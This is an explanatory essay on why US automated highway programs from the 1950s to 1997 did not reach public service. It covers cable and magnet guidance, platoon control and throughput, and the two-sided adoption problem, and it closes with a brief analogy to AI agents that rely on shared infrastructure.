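# Why automated highway programs failed, and what that implies for AI agents that need shared infrastructure

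## Two ways to automate a car: equip the road or equip the vehicle

An automated highway system is a road and a fleet of cars equipped to work together so that the cars drive themselves on it. American engineers planned such systems from the 1950s to the 1990s, mainly to fit more traffic onto existing freeways and to remove the driver errors behind most crashes. The largest program, run from 1994 by a public-private body called the National Automated Highway System Consortium ("the consortium"), demonstrated working cars on a San Diego freeway in August 1997 and lost its federal funding within months. Work on automation continued with self-contained vehicles, which use their own sensors and computers to drive on ordinary roads.

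The two approaches differ in how many parties must act before a car can drive itself. A self-contained vehicle needs a maker and a buyer. An automated highway system also needs a highway agency willing to install equipment or set aside a lane, and enough other drivers with matching cars to make the lane worthwhile. Infrastructure-dependent autonomy is automation that works, or is worthwhile, only if parties other than its maker install or adopt something.

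### The work of driving

A highway driver does several jobs at once, and a designer can assign most of them to the car, to a group of cars in radio contact, or to equipment along the road.

To keep its lane, a car has to detect its position between the lane's edges and steer back when it drifts. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), hereafter the 1998 review, is a committee's assessment of the US program as it closed. It describes three things a car's sensors could follow: the lane markings, the road shoulder, or special equipment in the roadway, such as magnetic markers. Of these, only the special equipment would have to be added to existing roads.

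A car can keep its distance by measuring the gap to the car in front and adjusting its speed. Carmakers were developing this as adaptive cruise control when the 1998 review appeared. A car working alone can react only after its sensors detect that the car ahead is slowing. If the car ahead sends a radio message as it brakes, the follower can brake at almost the same moment, so the safe gap is shorter. Shorter gaps make it possible to form a platoon, a group of automated cars driving a few metres apart under joint control.

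A car changing lanes by itself has to look for an opening, but cars that communicate can create one. Varaiya (1991), in *Aspects of IVHS Architecture Design* (IVHS stands for intelligent vehicle-highway systems), outlined an exchange of messages in which neighbouring cars either hold a space free until the manoeuvre is over or adjust their speed to create one. When a lone car detects an obstacle, it brakes or changes lanes if it can. Connected cars can also pass a warning along and coordinate their moves, and a highway agency can fence the lane to keep out debris and animals.

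Managing traffic flow is the exception, because no car can do it alone. Preventing a jam requires information about several kilometres of road, and someone has to set target speeds or hold cars back at the entrance.

Varaiya, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, sorted tasks like these by how fast they must happen, how much of the road they affect and how much information they need. Spacing takes seconds and affects one car and its neighbours. A lane change takes about a minute and affects the cars nearby. Target speeds change over minutes and need data from a few kilometres of road, while routes change over an hour and need data from the whole network. He therefore gave spacing and lane changes to computers in each car, target speeds to one controller for each stretch of highway, and routes to one or a few controllers for the network. Equipping the road usually meant changing the car too.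 Even in this plan for full automation, most of the computing was in the vehicle, which he counted as a strength because a fault would then do only local damage.

### From the independent car to the controlled road

*An Overview of Automated Highway Systems* (Cheon, 2003) arranges the consortium's candidate designs by how much of this work moves from the car to the road. The table below condenses that scheme, and its position column covers both lane and distance.

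| Design | Position | Changing lanes | Obstacles | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Car senses the road and the car ahead | Car finds a gap and moves in | Car brakes, or changes lane if possible | None |
| Cooperative | Car's sensors, plus messages from other cars | Cars negotiate | Car senses and warns; cars coordinate | None |
| Infrastructure-supported | As in the cooperative design, within guidelines from the roadside | Cars negotiate | Car or roadside senses; cars coordinate | Roadside system monitors traffic and sends settings to local groups of cars |
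| Infrastructure-managed | Car's sensors, plus messages from cars and roadside as needed | Car sends a request; roadside system commands the cars around it | Roadside system sends commands | Roadside system monitors single cars and commands them as needed, including at entry and exit |
| Infrastructure-controlled | Roadside system senses positions and commands throttle, brakes and steering | Roadside system works out who must move from origins and destinations | Roadside system sends commands | Roadside system optimises traffic by controlling each car |

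In the autonomous design, the car is self-contained. In the cooperative design, cars rely on messages from other cars or from the roadside, so an owner depends on what other drivers have bought even where the highway agency has done nothing. The infrastructure-supported design adds a lane reserved for automated cars.

Planners wanted a dedicated lane to increase throughput, the number of vehicles that pass a point in one lane in an hour. The Transportation Research Board committee expected little gain from self-contained vehicles, since they would share lanes with human drivers and probably could not follow more closely or drive faster. Varaiya thought better information and advice for drivers might raise capacity by 15 percent at most, while he estimated a two- to threefold gain under full automation, using models he admitted were simple. Neither estimate covers automated cars mixed with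 ordinary traffic, which was the case that later mattered.

The two approaches also divide costs differently between the public and motorists. In the committee's account, self-contained vehicles might need minimal public investment but would cost motorists more, whereas a well-equipped road could spare drivers some of the expensive electronics. Government Technology reported that Dick Bishop, who managed the program at the Federal Highway Administration, estimated the cost of equipping a mile of road at less than $10,000, compared with $1 million to $100 million to build a mile of new highway. The lower figure covers only the technology, on an existing lane. An agency that had to add a lane would also have to pay for construction. In the 1998 review, that averaged $2.8 million a mile for new federal-aid highway, excluding land, and more than $1 million a mile for widening and similar work.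 Converting an existing lane would take it away from other drivers. In WardsAuto's *Intelligent transportation*, which appeared before the San Diego demonstration, a Chrysler manager doubted that intelligent highways made much sense "if you have to redo the infrastructure".

### The two-sided adoption problem

Cheon recounts that people in the program who favoured gradual introduction thought governments could not justify spending public money on lanes that only a few cars, mostly owned by the affluent, would use in the early years. They added that even drivers who could afford the equipment might not buy it if only one or a few corridors had a lane for it. This is a two-sided adoption problem, in which each of two groups gains from investing only if the other invests too.

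This example uses invented numbers. A road authority pays 10 to build an automated lane and gains 30 from it, but only if drivers buy cars that can use it. A driver pays 2 to equip a cooperative vehicle and gains 5, but only if the lane exists. The driver can instead pay 4 for a self-contained car and gain the same 5 whatever anyone else does. All drivers are assumed to choose alike, so one driver represents them all. Each cell shows the authority's net gain, followed by the driver's.

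| | Cooperative car | Self-contained car | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority builds the lane** | 20, 3 | −10, 1 | −10, 0 |
| **Authority does not build** | 0, −2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

An outcome is stable if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The shared system is stable because the authority would fall from 20 to 0 by not building the lane, and the driver would fall from 3 to 1 by switching to a self-contained car. Self-contained cars without a lane are also stable, even though both sides would be better off with the shared system. The authority would lose 10 by building a lane that nobody can use, and the driver would fall from 1 to −2 by buying equipment for a lane that does not exist.

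The outcome depends on what drivers and the road authority expect of each other. If a driver thinks the authority will build the lane with probability *p*, the cooperative car has an expected payoff of 5*p* − 2. With no self-contained car on the market, that beats doing nothing when *p* is above 40 percent. If drivers can instead buy a self-contained car with a certain payoff of 1, *p* must be above 60 percent. By the same reasoning, the authority should build the lane only if it thinks the chance that drivers will equip their cars is better than one in three. The self-contained car therefore raises the confidence drivers need before they commit to the shared system, even though the finished shared system would leave both sides better off than the self-contained car does.

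The self-contained car has stand-alone benefit, which is what an adopter gains even if nobody else adopts. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, a founding paper on markets with network effects, Katz and Shapiro (1985) wrote a buyer's willingness to pay as *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the product's basic worth to that buyer and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network the buyer expects to have *y* members, with *v*(0) = 0. In the example, the self-contained car's value is all *r* and the cooperative car's is all *v*. Their analysis covers telephones, where users gain from each other directly, and computers, where buyers gain because a popular machine attracts more software. Cars and lanes resemble the computer case. Buyers must choose before they know how large a network will become, so Katz and Shapiro found that when rival products are incompatible, the same costs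 and tastes can lead to several different outcomes, each matching what buyers expected.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) reviews ways out of this problem. Small subsidies often fail. In the example, a grant of 1 to the driver leaves the cooperative car at −1 without a lane, still behind the self-contained car, and the grant would have to exceed 3 to change the driver's choice. Having one side move first works better. If the authority builds the lane first and the driver can see it, the cooperative car becomes the driver's best choice, so an authority that foresees this will build. This reasoning is fairly convincing with two players but shakier with many, because the early movers have to trust a long chain of later ones to reason the same way.

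It also requires that the players know what the others want. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that firms with complete information and identical preferences will not stay trapped in an inferior standard, but that firms with incomplete information can. A highway agency in the 1990s knew neither what the cars would cost nor how many people would trust them at close range. Some of the program's researchers wanted government to go first anyway, by converting at least one lane of a regional highway and automating public vehicles and buses before private cars. The consortium was closer to negotiation, one of four routes to compatibility that Farrell and Simcoe (2011) list. The others are following a leader, leaving the choice to individual adopters, and using converters that bridge incompatible systems.

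Delay makes the trap harder to escape. A driver who already owns a self-contained car has the gain of 5, and in the example, spending another 2 on lane equipment adds nothing, even if the lane opens. The example overstates the point, since a real dedicated lane might offer a faster trip, but the mechanism is known. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) found that when many people already own goods that work together and the change to a new standard must be gradual, early switchers bear most of the cost of incompatibility, which can hold back a better standard.

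The example also assumes that the finished system would be worth its cost to both sides, which the US program never established. Cheon called many of the promised benefits "fairly speculative". If the authority's true gain were 8 instead of 30, it would be right not to build, and there would be no coordination problem.

### What "failed" means

Automated highway systems failed in the sense that no US highway agency put one into regular public service, but nobody showed that they could not work. The consortium's demonstration and the tests before it involved thousands of miles of automated driving. Members of the Transportation Research Board committee disagreed about whether fully automated highways might eventually emerge and improve safety and capacity. They agreed that this could happen only over time, and that the program could not have chosen a preferred design within its seven years.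 Ten years after the San Diego demonstration, *The Dream of an Automated Highway* (Ferlis 2007), an article in the Federal Highway Administration's own magazine, still presented the technologies of an automated highway as a realistic forecast for 2050.

The demonstration did not prove the opposite. Its organisers designed it more to display the technology than to assess it, and some of the hard problems were off the highway. The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program*, a short summary of the 1998 review, gives the example of a high-volume urban freeway, where automation could bring far more cars into a city centre whose local streets were already full.

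Builders of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software or on the web, now face a similar choice. Some agents use the pages and buttons made for people, much as a self-contained car uses ordinary roads. Others depend on agent protocols (shared formats through which agents reach tools, services or other agents) and on identity systems that many parties must adopt. It is unclear whether agents that need this shared infrastructure face the same trap as the automated highway or offer enough stand-alone benefit to escape it.

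## Guide wires, radio and the first automated highway projects, 1939 to 1991

General Motors gave the automated highway its first large audience at the 1939 New York World's Fair. Its Futurama ride carried visitors past a miniature landscape set in 1960. *History of Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Auer, Feese and Lockwood, 2016) describes the exhibit as showing automated cars with radio controls that kept them a proper distance apart. The United States had no interstate network at the time, and many visitors did not own a car.

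In 1953 Vladimir Zworykin, best known for his work on television, and his colleagues at RCA, the radio and television company, steered a miniature car along wires on the floor of their laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey. Leland Hancock, a traffic engineer in Nebraska, read about the model in a magazine, wrote to Zworykin and spent the next four years arranging a test on a real highway.

### How a car follows a cable and detects the car ahead

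Zworykin and Flory's *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway* describes the full-size design. For steering, a cable under the centre of the lane carries a high-frequency current, and a pickup coil on each side of the car receives a signal from it. A circuit combines the two signals so that they cancel when the car is centred, and the wheels stay straight. If the car drifts left, its right coil moves closer to the cable, so that coil's signal grows and the left one weakens. The imbalance drives the power steering until the car is back over the cable.

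Keeping a distance took more equipment in the road:

1. Wire loops about the size of a car lie in the pavement, one after another, each connected to a detector at the roadside.
2. A car passing over a loop changes the loop's inductance (its electrical response to a changing current), and the detector registers the change.
3. The detector switches on an antenna that runs back under the pavement behind the loop. The antenna transmits for a short time after the car has gone, so a band of radio signal, the "flying tail", follows the car down the road.
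4. A receiver in the next car picks up the signal if that car comes too close. The signal can sound a buzzer or, in a complete system, ease off the accelerator and apply the brakes.

The car in front needed no equipment, because the loops responded to any vehicle, so an equipped car could share a lane with ordinary ones. Zworykin and Flory considered this essential, since nobody could convert thousands of miles of road and tens of millions of cars at once. The highway agency could also lengthen the tail in bad weather.

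### Why the equipment went into the road

In a 1975 interview, Zworykin said his idea was that "control of automobiles should be done by the road". He and Flory justified this in their paper on grounds of maintenance, because highway staff could look after equipment that was part of the highway.

Computers in the 1950s were too large to mount in a moving vehicle and too slow to process images and sensor data in real time, as Melba Kurman and Hod Lipson explain in an introduction to Mechanix Illustrated's *Electronic Highway of the Future* (2017), which reprints an RCA article of 1958. A buried cable avoided the problem because it reduced steering to comparing two signals. John O'Maha, a civil engineer at the State University of Iowa who commented on Zworykin and Flory's paper, thought independent devices "preferable" but found it hard to imagine one that could steer without some reference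 in or beside the road. He knew of proposals to follow coloured stripes with photoelectric cells. He also noted that instruments that timed a returning pulse were poor at measuring the short distances between cars. The flying tail made such instruments unnecessary.

Onboard sensing was still unreliable twenty years later. RCA was developing a car radar by 1978 and, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history, worked to reduce the radar's false alarms. A false alarm could have been dangerous if it made the car brake at the wrong moment.

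### The RCA and General Motors tests

On 10 October 1957 RCA and the Nebraska roads department demonstrated the system on a strip about 100 metres long at a new intersection outside Lincoln. According to *Hands off the wheel* (Hicks, 2021), an RCA employee drove with the windshield blacked out and held his course by watching a meter needle, while a bell and a light warned him when he came too close to the car ahead. The test showed that the road could supply the right information, but a person still did the steering and braking. The state spent about $500, mostly on wire and installation, and RCA supplied the electronics.

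The loops had the longest trial. In an earlier test at the same site, one installation counted 41,039 vehicles over 101 days, through snow and rain. Its count was 97.1 percent accurate when compared with an ordinary pneumatic counter, even though a badly balanced circuit had cut its sensitivity to less than half of what the engineers intended.

General Motors, which had sponsored some of RCA's early research, also paid for its own experiments. Its 1956 concept car, the Firebird II, had only simulated instruments for a cable-guided road. *Flight of the Firebirds* (1959), a General Motors booklet for employees, recounts how two of the company's researchers then built a real system and buried a cable in the test track near Detroit in January 1958. Probes under the front bumper sent signals to an analog computer in the glove box, which controlled the steering, and the car followed the cable with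 nobody's hands on the wheel. The Firebird III, later that year, combined cable guidance with a speed control and a single stick that replaced the wheel and pedals. The speed control and stick could work on existing roads, but the cable guidance required a highway agency to install the cable.

By 1960 RCA had full-size cars that steered themselves and kept their distance from the car ahead on its own track in Princeton. Infostory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner*, which reposts articles from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quotes a reporter who rode in one. The car followed another at 80 to 100 feet and stopped smoothly 20 feet behind it. On a second run it failed to react to a stationary car, and the demonstrator had to brake by foot. He later said he had probably forgotten to flip a switch.

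RCA planned to solve the two-sided adoption problem in stages. Highway agencies would first install loops that switched on roadside warning lights, which any driver could see. Some drivers would then buy receivers that gave a warning on the dashboard, and automatic steering and braking would come last. The first stage would be useful to an agency on its own, since the lights would help in fog and on blind curves, but an agency could also stop there. The detector was the part of the project that lasted. History Nebraska's *Lincoln Car Drives Itself* traces today's technology for detecting vehicles in the roadway back to it.

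No other state followed Nebraska. In a letter of June 1958, Flory blamed a "tangle of administrative troubles on the national scale". A few years later RCA proposed that the US Department of Commerce build a test road, with two lanes of a four-lane highway equipped for five miles and a single organisation in charge. Neither RCA nor General Motors built a public automated highway, and both moved on to other work after more than a decade.

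*Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, a note on the project from The Henry Ford museum, gives cost as the reason. George Brown, RCA's vice-president for research, gave a fuller explanation at the time in *Comments on an Electronic Highway*. He expected the equipment to be a small part of the cost of a road and thought the technology could go into any highway and any car. The obstacle he described was the number of miles of ordinary road and the number of cars without receivers.

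### From comfort to capacity

RCA's engineers justified their work on automated highways by safety from the start. Zworykin and Flory began their paper with the more than 100 people who died on American roads each day, and mentioned better use of the highway only briefly. In a 1960 lecture recalled in The Engineer's *July 1960 an automatically fast lane to the future*, Flory argued that accidents cost the United States as much as the fuel its vehicles burned. RCA also promised convenience, and the 1958 article in its magazine described drivers reading, talking or catching up on office work. The Transportation Research Board committee describes General Motors' early vision in similar terms, with drivers reading the newspaper over coffee, but its comment that safety and highway capacity "had yet to be emphasized" overlooks RCA's emphasis on safety.

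Increasing road capacity became a main argument for automation in the 1960s, as the new freeways filled. Fenton, Cosgriff and colleagues at Ohio State University argued for automating cars on grounds of both capacity and safety in *One approach to highway automation* (1968). The following year, Robert Fenton and Karl Olson argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that building more highways would take too much money and land. They expected the equipment in each car to cost several hundred dollars, and the computers and sensors for the road to cost $20,000 to $200,000 per lane-mile. They cited estimates that automation could increase capacity by up to 800 percent.

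The new aim of increasing throughput made automation more dependent on shared infrastructure, because a single automated car can let its driver read the newspaper but does little to increase the number of cars a road can carry.

According to *Automated highway studies at the Ohio State University* (Fenton and Mayhan, 1991), the university's program ran from 1964 to 1980. The Federal Highway Administration paid for the last three years. The final report, *Fundamental Studies in Automatic Vehicle Control* (Fenton, Mayhan and colleagues, 1981), describes four levels of control: a central computer for the network, a controller for each region, a computer for each sector of road, and the equipment in the car. The sector computer would work out where each car should be and send it commands.

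In the closing demonstration, two test cars ran one second apart, and a car starting from a standstill merged one second ahead of another travelling at 26.8 metres per second (60 miles an hour). At that interval, a steady stream of cars would amount to 3,600 vehicles an hour in one lane. This was a useful result but far short of the highest estimates. A flow of 3,600 would be an eightfold gain only over a lane carrying 450 vehicles an hour, and a busy freeway lane carries several times that.

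The team also showed that equipment in the car could take on more of the steering. A microprocessor-based controller kept a car within 6.3 centimetres of its path. An experimental radar could steer without the cable, but it still needed a purpose-built reflecting wall beside the track. When the contract ended in September 1980, the researchers asked for further work on emergencies, radar and computers inside the car.

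### The federal program and its end in 1980

Ohio State's last contract belonged to a federal effort that had begun in the 1960s. Lyle Saxton, who worked on it, recalls in *Mobility 2000 and the Roots of IVHS* that the Bureau of Public Roads, the Federal Highway Administration's predecessor, tested automated driving on test tracks and on interstate lanes that had not yet opened. The effort's best-known project was a route guidance system in which equipment at intersections would send directions to a display in the car. The bureau tried it at two intersections in Washington, but a congressional appropriations committee refused the project's budget in 1971. Auer and colleagues attribute the project's end to the cost of the infrastructure. Also in 1971, a federal transport plan for the Northeast recommended more research on automated highways and a law that would let new highways accommodate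 automation later, but the money and political support for a full national program never came.

Another obstacle was agreeing on a single system. Lawrence Hafstad, who ran General Motors' research laboratories, told *National Geographic* in 1969 that automated highways were already technically feasible. In the extract in Afflictor's *I Drove A Remarkable Vehicle*, he added that before anyone installed the first mile, "everyone will have to agree on just which system is to be used".

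In the late 1970s the Department of Transportation paid General Motors for a paper study of automated highway designs. *Systems Studies of Automated Highway Systems* (Bender, Boldig and colleagues, 1981) compared the designs in order to recommend one, along with a plan for introducing it. According to *An overview of systems studies of automated highway systems* (Bender, 1991), the study favoured designs that would disrupt existing highways least and add least to their cost. The aim was a system that the country could deploy before the end of the century, but the study did not produce a working road.

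Federal funding for this work stopped in 1980. Saxton blames a "dramatic downturn" in such research on the administration that took office in 1981, whose appointees generally opposed advanced research. But the funding had already ended, so the change of government is a better explanation for why the work did not resume than for why it stopped.

### Congestion, California and the 1991 act

Growing traffic revived interest in automated highways. By the mid-1980s Americans were driving about twice as many miles as in the late 1960s, and more than half of peak-hour traffic on urban interstates was congested. The California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) concluded that no realistic amount of construction could keep congestion from getting worse, and that voters would not accept the fuel taxes to pay for it. In October 1986 it held a three-day conference on new vehicle and highway technology,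 which the Berkeley professor William Garrison helped to organise.

The University of California's PATH program grew out of the same partnership between the state and the university. *Sketch of an IVHS Systems Architecture* (Varaiya and Shladover, 1991) uses its original name, the Program on Advanced Technology for the Highway. PATH's work included Varaiya's division of driving tasks between cars and roadside computers. Unlike the earlier projects, PATH had a sponsor with its own congestion problem and roads on which to try a solution, and it lasted long enough to join the consortium in 1994.

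Some attendees of the Caltrans conference later formed Mobility 2000, an informal group from government, industry and universities that pressed for a national program. They could point to rival efforts abroad, such as Europe's Prometheus project. Experimental cars that steered by camera were also beginning to appear. Congress responded with the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, which authorised more than $650 million over six years for research and demonstrations of intelligent vehicle-highway systems.

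One clause of the act, Section 6054(b), required the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle from which fully automated systems could later follow, and to include research on how people would use them. It set a goal of having "the first fully automated roadway or an automated test track" in operation by 1997. The system also had to allow for equipment in both new and existing vehicles, which would have let people use it with cars they already owned.

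The clause did not define "fully automated" or specify how to divide the work between car and road, whether automated cars would have a dedicated lane, or who would pay for the finished system. Either a test track or a public road would satisfy the goal, and the Department of Transportation interpreted the deadline as requiring a demonstration. The Federal Highway Administration's first plan, in 1992, described cars that could operate on highways with and without instruments, so the choice between equipping the road and equipping the car was still open.

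## The US program and its 1997 demonstration

The US Department of Transportation planned to go further than the 1991 act required. It wanted to have a tested prototype by 2002, along with a specification for one preferred automated highway system that later systems would build on. In December 1993 it invited companies, universities and public agencies to form a consortium for the work. Two groups applied, one led by General Motors and one by the engineering company TRW. According to the Transportation Research Board committee, the General Motors group won largely because its members came from so many of the industries involved. It began work in October 1994.

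### The consortium's members and plan

General Motors and Delco Electronics were responsible for developing the vehicles, and Hughes Electronics was responsible for communications and systems engineering. Carnegie Mellon University worked on vehicle robotics, and Berkeley's PATH program worked on vehicle control. Lockheed Martin handled system integration, Parsons Brinckerhoff handled traffic engineering, and Bechtel handled infrastructure and environmental questions. Caltrans, the ninth core member, was the only one that ran highways. More than 125 other organisations, including state and local governments, joined as associates who could comment on the work.

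The core members paid at least a fifth of the costs and made decisions by consensus. The department gave them six milestones:

1. Set performance and design objectives.
2. Demonstrate that automated driving is technically feasible.
3. Describe several workable designs and the criteria for judging them.
4. Select a preferred design, with the main interest groups taking part.
5. Build and test a prototype.
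6. Document the specifications, standards, costs, benefits and steps for introducing the system.

The 1997 demonstration took place before the consortium had chosen a design, so the cars that ran were not prototypes of the planned system. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997), three Carnegie Mellon engineers, describe the original schedule in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*. The consortium was to spend two years after the demonstration building three different systems, then choose one and test the final prototype until 2002.

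By the time of the demonstration, the program was already moving away from a single design. Jim Rillings, the consortium's program manager, told Government Technology that he expected "a basket of options" for regional agencies to choose from. Regional systems would still need common standards, so that a truck equipped for a system in New York could use one in California.

### How a platoon works

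PATH's platoon was the design aimed most directly at congestion. It steered using permanent magnets set into the pavement a little more than a metre apart along the centre of the lane. Sensors under the car's front and rear bumpers measured the magnetic field. A computer compared the reading with a stored map of a magnet's field to work out how far the car was from the centre, and a motor on the steering column corrected the error. California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, a fact sheet on the demonstration, reports that the tracking error was less than three inches and that the system also worked in rain, snow and poor visibility.

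Unlike RCA's cable, the magnets needed no electric current. They could also carry information. Installers could set each magnet with its north or south pole facing up, and a sequence of poles could warn of a curve ahead. Thorpe and his co-authors report that driverless trucks at a Nevada test track, which had followed a buried cable for more than 800,000 kilometres, had no such warning and overshot at the start and end of every bend.

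For spacing, each car measures the gap ahead by radar. It also receives radio messages giving the speed and acceleration of the car directly in front and of the platoon's lead car. The control system updates the throttle and brakes 50 times a second. Rajamani, Choi and colleagues (2000), in *Design and Experimental Implementation of Longitudinal Control for a Platoon*, published the rule each car uses to choose its acceleration *a*. With their suggested setting for damping, it becomes:

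*a* = (1 − *C*)*a*ₚ + *C a*ₗ − (2 − *C*)*ω*(*v* − *v*ₚ) − *C ω*(*v* − *v*ₗ) − *ω*²*e*

Here *v* is the car's own speed, and the subscripts p and l stand for the preceding and lead cars. The first two terms copy the acceleration of those two cars, and *C*, a number from 0 up to 1, sets how much weight the lead car gets. The next two terms slow the car if it is going faster than either of them. The last term corrects *e*, the distance by which the car is too close, and *ω* sets how sharply the car reacts. Radar can supply *e* and the closing speed, but the accelerations and the lead car's speed arrive by radio.

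The rule has to give the platoon string stability, meaning an error in one gap does not grow as it passes from car to car towards the back. Otherwise a small error between the second and third cars could become a large one between the seventh and eighth. *Multiplatooning Leaders Positioning and Cooperative Behavior Algorithms of Communicant Automated Vehicles* (Fernandes and Nunes, 2015) credits Rajamani with the finding that cars keeping a constant gap need radio for this because their own sensors are not enough. A car in a platoon therefore cannot keep the short gap unless the car in front is transmitting.

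To leave, a car sends a request to the lead car, which grants it if no other car is manoeuvring. The departing car and the one behind it drop back, the departing car changes lanes, and the rest close up.

### How many cars a lane can carry

The throughput of a platooned lane follows from the length of road that each platoon takes up. Let *N* be the number of cars in a platoon, *L* the length of a car, *d* the gap between cars in the platoon and *D* the gap between one platoon and the next, with all distances in metres. A platoon contains *N* cars and *N* − 1 short gaps, and one long gap separates it from the next platoon, so it needs *NL* + (*N* − 1)*d* + *D* metres of lane. If *v* is the speed in metres per second, dividing that length by *v* gives the time between the arrival of one platoon and the next. Each arrival brings *N* cars, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

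vehicles per hour = 3600*vN* / (*NL* + (*N* − 1)*d* + *D*)

Suppose 5-metre cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour) in platoons of ten, with 2 metres between cars and 60 metres between platoons. Each platoon takes up 128 metres of lane (50 for the cars, 18 for the gaps between them and 60 for the gap to the next platoon), so the lane carries about 8,400 vehicles an hour. Automated cars travelling singly, 30 metres apart, take up 35 metres each, so the lane carries about 3,100 an hour. The consortium assumed 2,200 an hour for human drivers, which at this speed means a gap of about 44 metres between cars.

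Platoons gain so much because ten cars share one long gap. Platoons of 20 would raise the figure to about 10,900, but each added car helps less than the one before. With these gaps and this speed, the figure could not exceed about 15,400, however long the platoons were.

Karaaslan, Varaiya and Walrand (1990), in *Two Proposals To Improve Freeway Traffic Flow*, had used an equivalent expression for the density of platooned traffic. They estimated that platoons of 20 would increase a freeway's capacity about fourfold, and called their model speculative because they had no data from real platoons. The consortium's computer models, whose results appear in the 1998 review, gave a wide range:

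| Arrangement | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| Human drivers (assumed) | 2,200 |
| Lone automated cars in a dedicated lane | 1,500 to 5,000 |
| Platoons in a dedicated lane | 2,300 to 11,000 |
| Lone automated cars in mixed traffic | Little gain |

The highest results came from the largest platoons. The lowest result for lone cars was below the figure for human drivers, so automation could reduce throughput if engineers chose cautious gaps between cars. At 30 metres per second, 1,500 vehicles an hour means a gap of 67 metres.

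All these figures are upper limits, because the models included no trucks and let no car enter or leave between the two ends of the road. Godbole and Lygeros (2000), in *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems*, call such figures "pipeline capacity" and expect real lanes to carry less. PATH estimated that eight-car platoons with the 6.5-metre gaps it used in San Diego would carry about 5,700 vehicles an hour at 65 miles an hour. It cut that estimate by a quarter, to 4,300, to allow for manoeuvring at entrances and exits, which is still about twice the figure for human drivers.

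Filling such a highway would also be a problem. According to *Entrance Capacity of an Automated Highway System*, a road carrying 20,000 vehicles an hour across all its lanes would need an entrance and exit at least about every 2 kilometres. It was also unclear whether cars could leave their platoons fast enough for the exits to handle the traffic.

### Why the gain required dedicated lanes

In ordinary traffic, an equipped car would usually be behind one without a radio and would have to keep a normal distance.

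If a tenth of cars have the equipment and traffic mixes at random, only one car in a hundred will be an equipped car directly behind another equipped car. If those cars close up to 2 metres and all others keep the human gap, throughput in the example rises from 2,200 to about 2,220 vehicles an hour. With half the cars equipped, it reaches about 2,800. In a summary of later research on mixed traffic, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) calls this chance grouping "opportunistic platooning". The alternative is to manage the lanes so that equipped cars come together and other vehicles move out.

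Thorpe's team gave two more reasons for separating platoons from other traffic. A platoon is long enough to block a merging lane, so cars joining the highway have to merge between platoons. People also react too slowly to drive safely at the short gaps within a platoon, so PATH's design kept the driver from taking control until the car had left both the platoon and the dedicated lane.

The gain in throughput therefore depended on a dedicated lane. The consortium estimated that a new automated lane would cost about as much as a new carpool lane, and it would need separate ramps. Many state transportation officials doubted that such lanes were practical, so the consortium was reluctant to drop mixed traffic from its list of designs, even though its own models showed little benefit from it.

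Some of the program's participants questioned whether automation needed its own lanes. The Federal Highway Administration's *An Hypothesized Evolution of an Automated Highway System* (1996) begins by noting that people often assumed it did. Thorpe (1997), in *Mixed Traffic and Automated Highways*, wrote that much of Carnegie Mellon's research was meant to find out whether automated cars could operate safely among human drivers. If they could, they would not have needed a dedicated lane, but the limit on throughput would have remained.

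### Collisions at short range

PATH argued that short gaps were safe because cars that close together would collide at a low relative speed. If one car suddenly brakes harder than the car behind it, a very small gap closes before their speeds differ much. For example, if the front car slows by an extra 2 metres per second every second, a follower 2 metres back hits it at a relative speed of about 2.8 metres per second. A follower 6.5 metres back hits it at about 5.1 metres per second, while one much further back has time to stop.

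The consortium modelled emergency braking and found that automated cars in radio contact were much safer than human drivers at the same speeds and distances. This comparison overstates the advantage of automation, because few people choose to drive that close. Automated cars outside platoons collided less often than those in platoons at most levels of throughput, but platoons had fewer high-speed collisions. Taking frequency and speed together, platoons looked safest when a lane carried more than 3,500 vehicles an hour. The Transportation Research Board committee called these analyses preliminary because the models could vary only a few assumptions.

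Godbole and Lygeros, whose work the consortium partly funded, reached a less favourable result. Cars in a platoon can avoid collisions if they coordinate their braking. The researchers examined what happens when a fault prevents coordination and each car brakes as hard as it can. In platoons of two or three, most impacts were below the researchers' safety threshold of 3 metres per second. Platoons of five or seven had a substantial chance of faster impacts. The outcome depended heavily on how much the cars differed in braking ability.

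They then increased the gap between platoons, *D* in the throughput formula, until a pile-up in one could not spread to the next. The extra distance removed most of the advantage of platooning, and platoons of up to seven cars carried about as much traffic as lone automated cars. Although Godbole and Lygeros regarded the result as more qualitative than quantitative, it affects the main argument for dedicated lanes. Lone automated cars would still have carried far more traffic than human drivers in their model, but the largest throughput estimates assumed platoons could follow each other safely at close range.

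### The platoon on Interstate 15

The demonstration took place in August 1997 on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15, north of San Diego. Concrete barriers separated the two lanes from the rest of the highway, and the lanes were closed to regular traffic at midday. Seven teams showed 26 vehicles, 21 of which could drive themselves. The Federal Highway Administration's newsletter, *Research & Technology Transporter* (1997), called the event "a complete success."

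PATH ran a platoon of eight Buick LeSabres that started together, accelerated to 60 miles an hour with 6.5 metres between them, and stopped together. On the way, the second car left the platoon, dropped back in the next lane and rejoined at the tail. Rajamani and colleagues report that the gaps at the back of the platoon, where errors would have built up, stayed within 20 centimetres of the target over the whole route, including steep hills. The cars ran for several hours a day over three weeks and carried more than a thousand visitors. The demonstration was strong evidence that the control system worked and that passengers would tolerate the short gaps.

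The demonstration was much weaker evidence about a working highway. The lanes had no intermediate ramps, so no car had to merge from one. The radio equipment could handle only one platoon, so the demonstration didn't test the gap between platoons, which the estimates of both throughput and safety depended on. The Buicks were also identical, and engineers had modified their transmissions to change gear at fixed speeds. Real traffic would include cars with different brakes, which mattered a great deal in Godbole and Lygeros's model.

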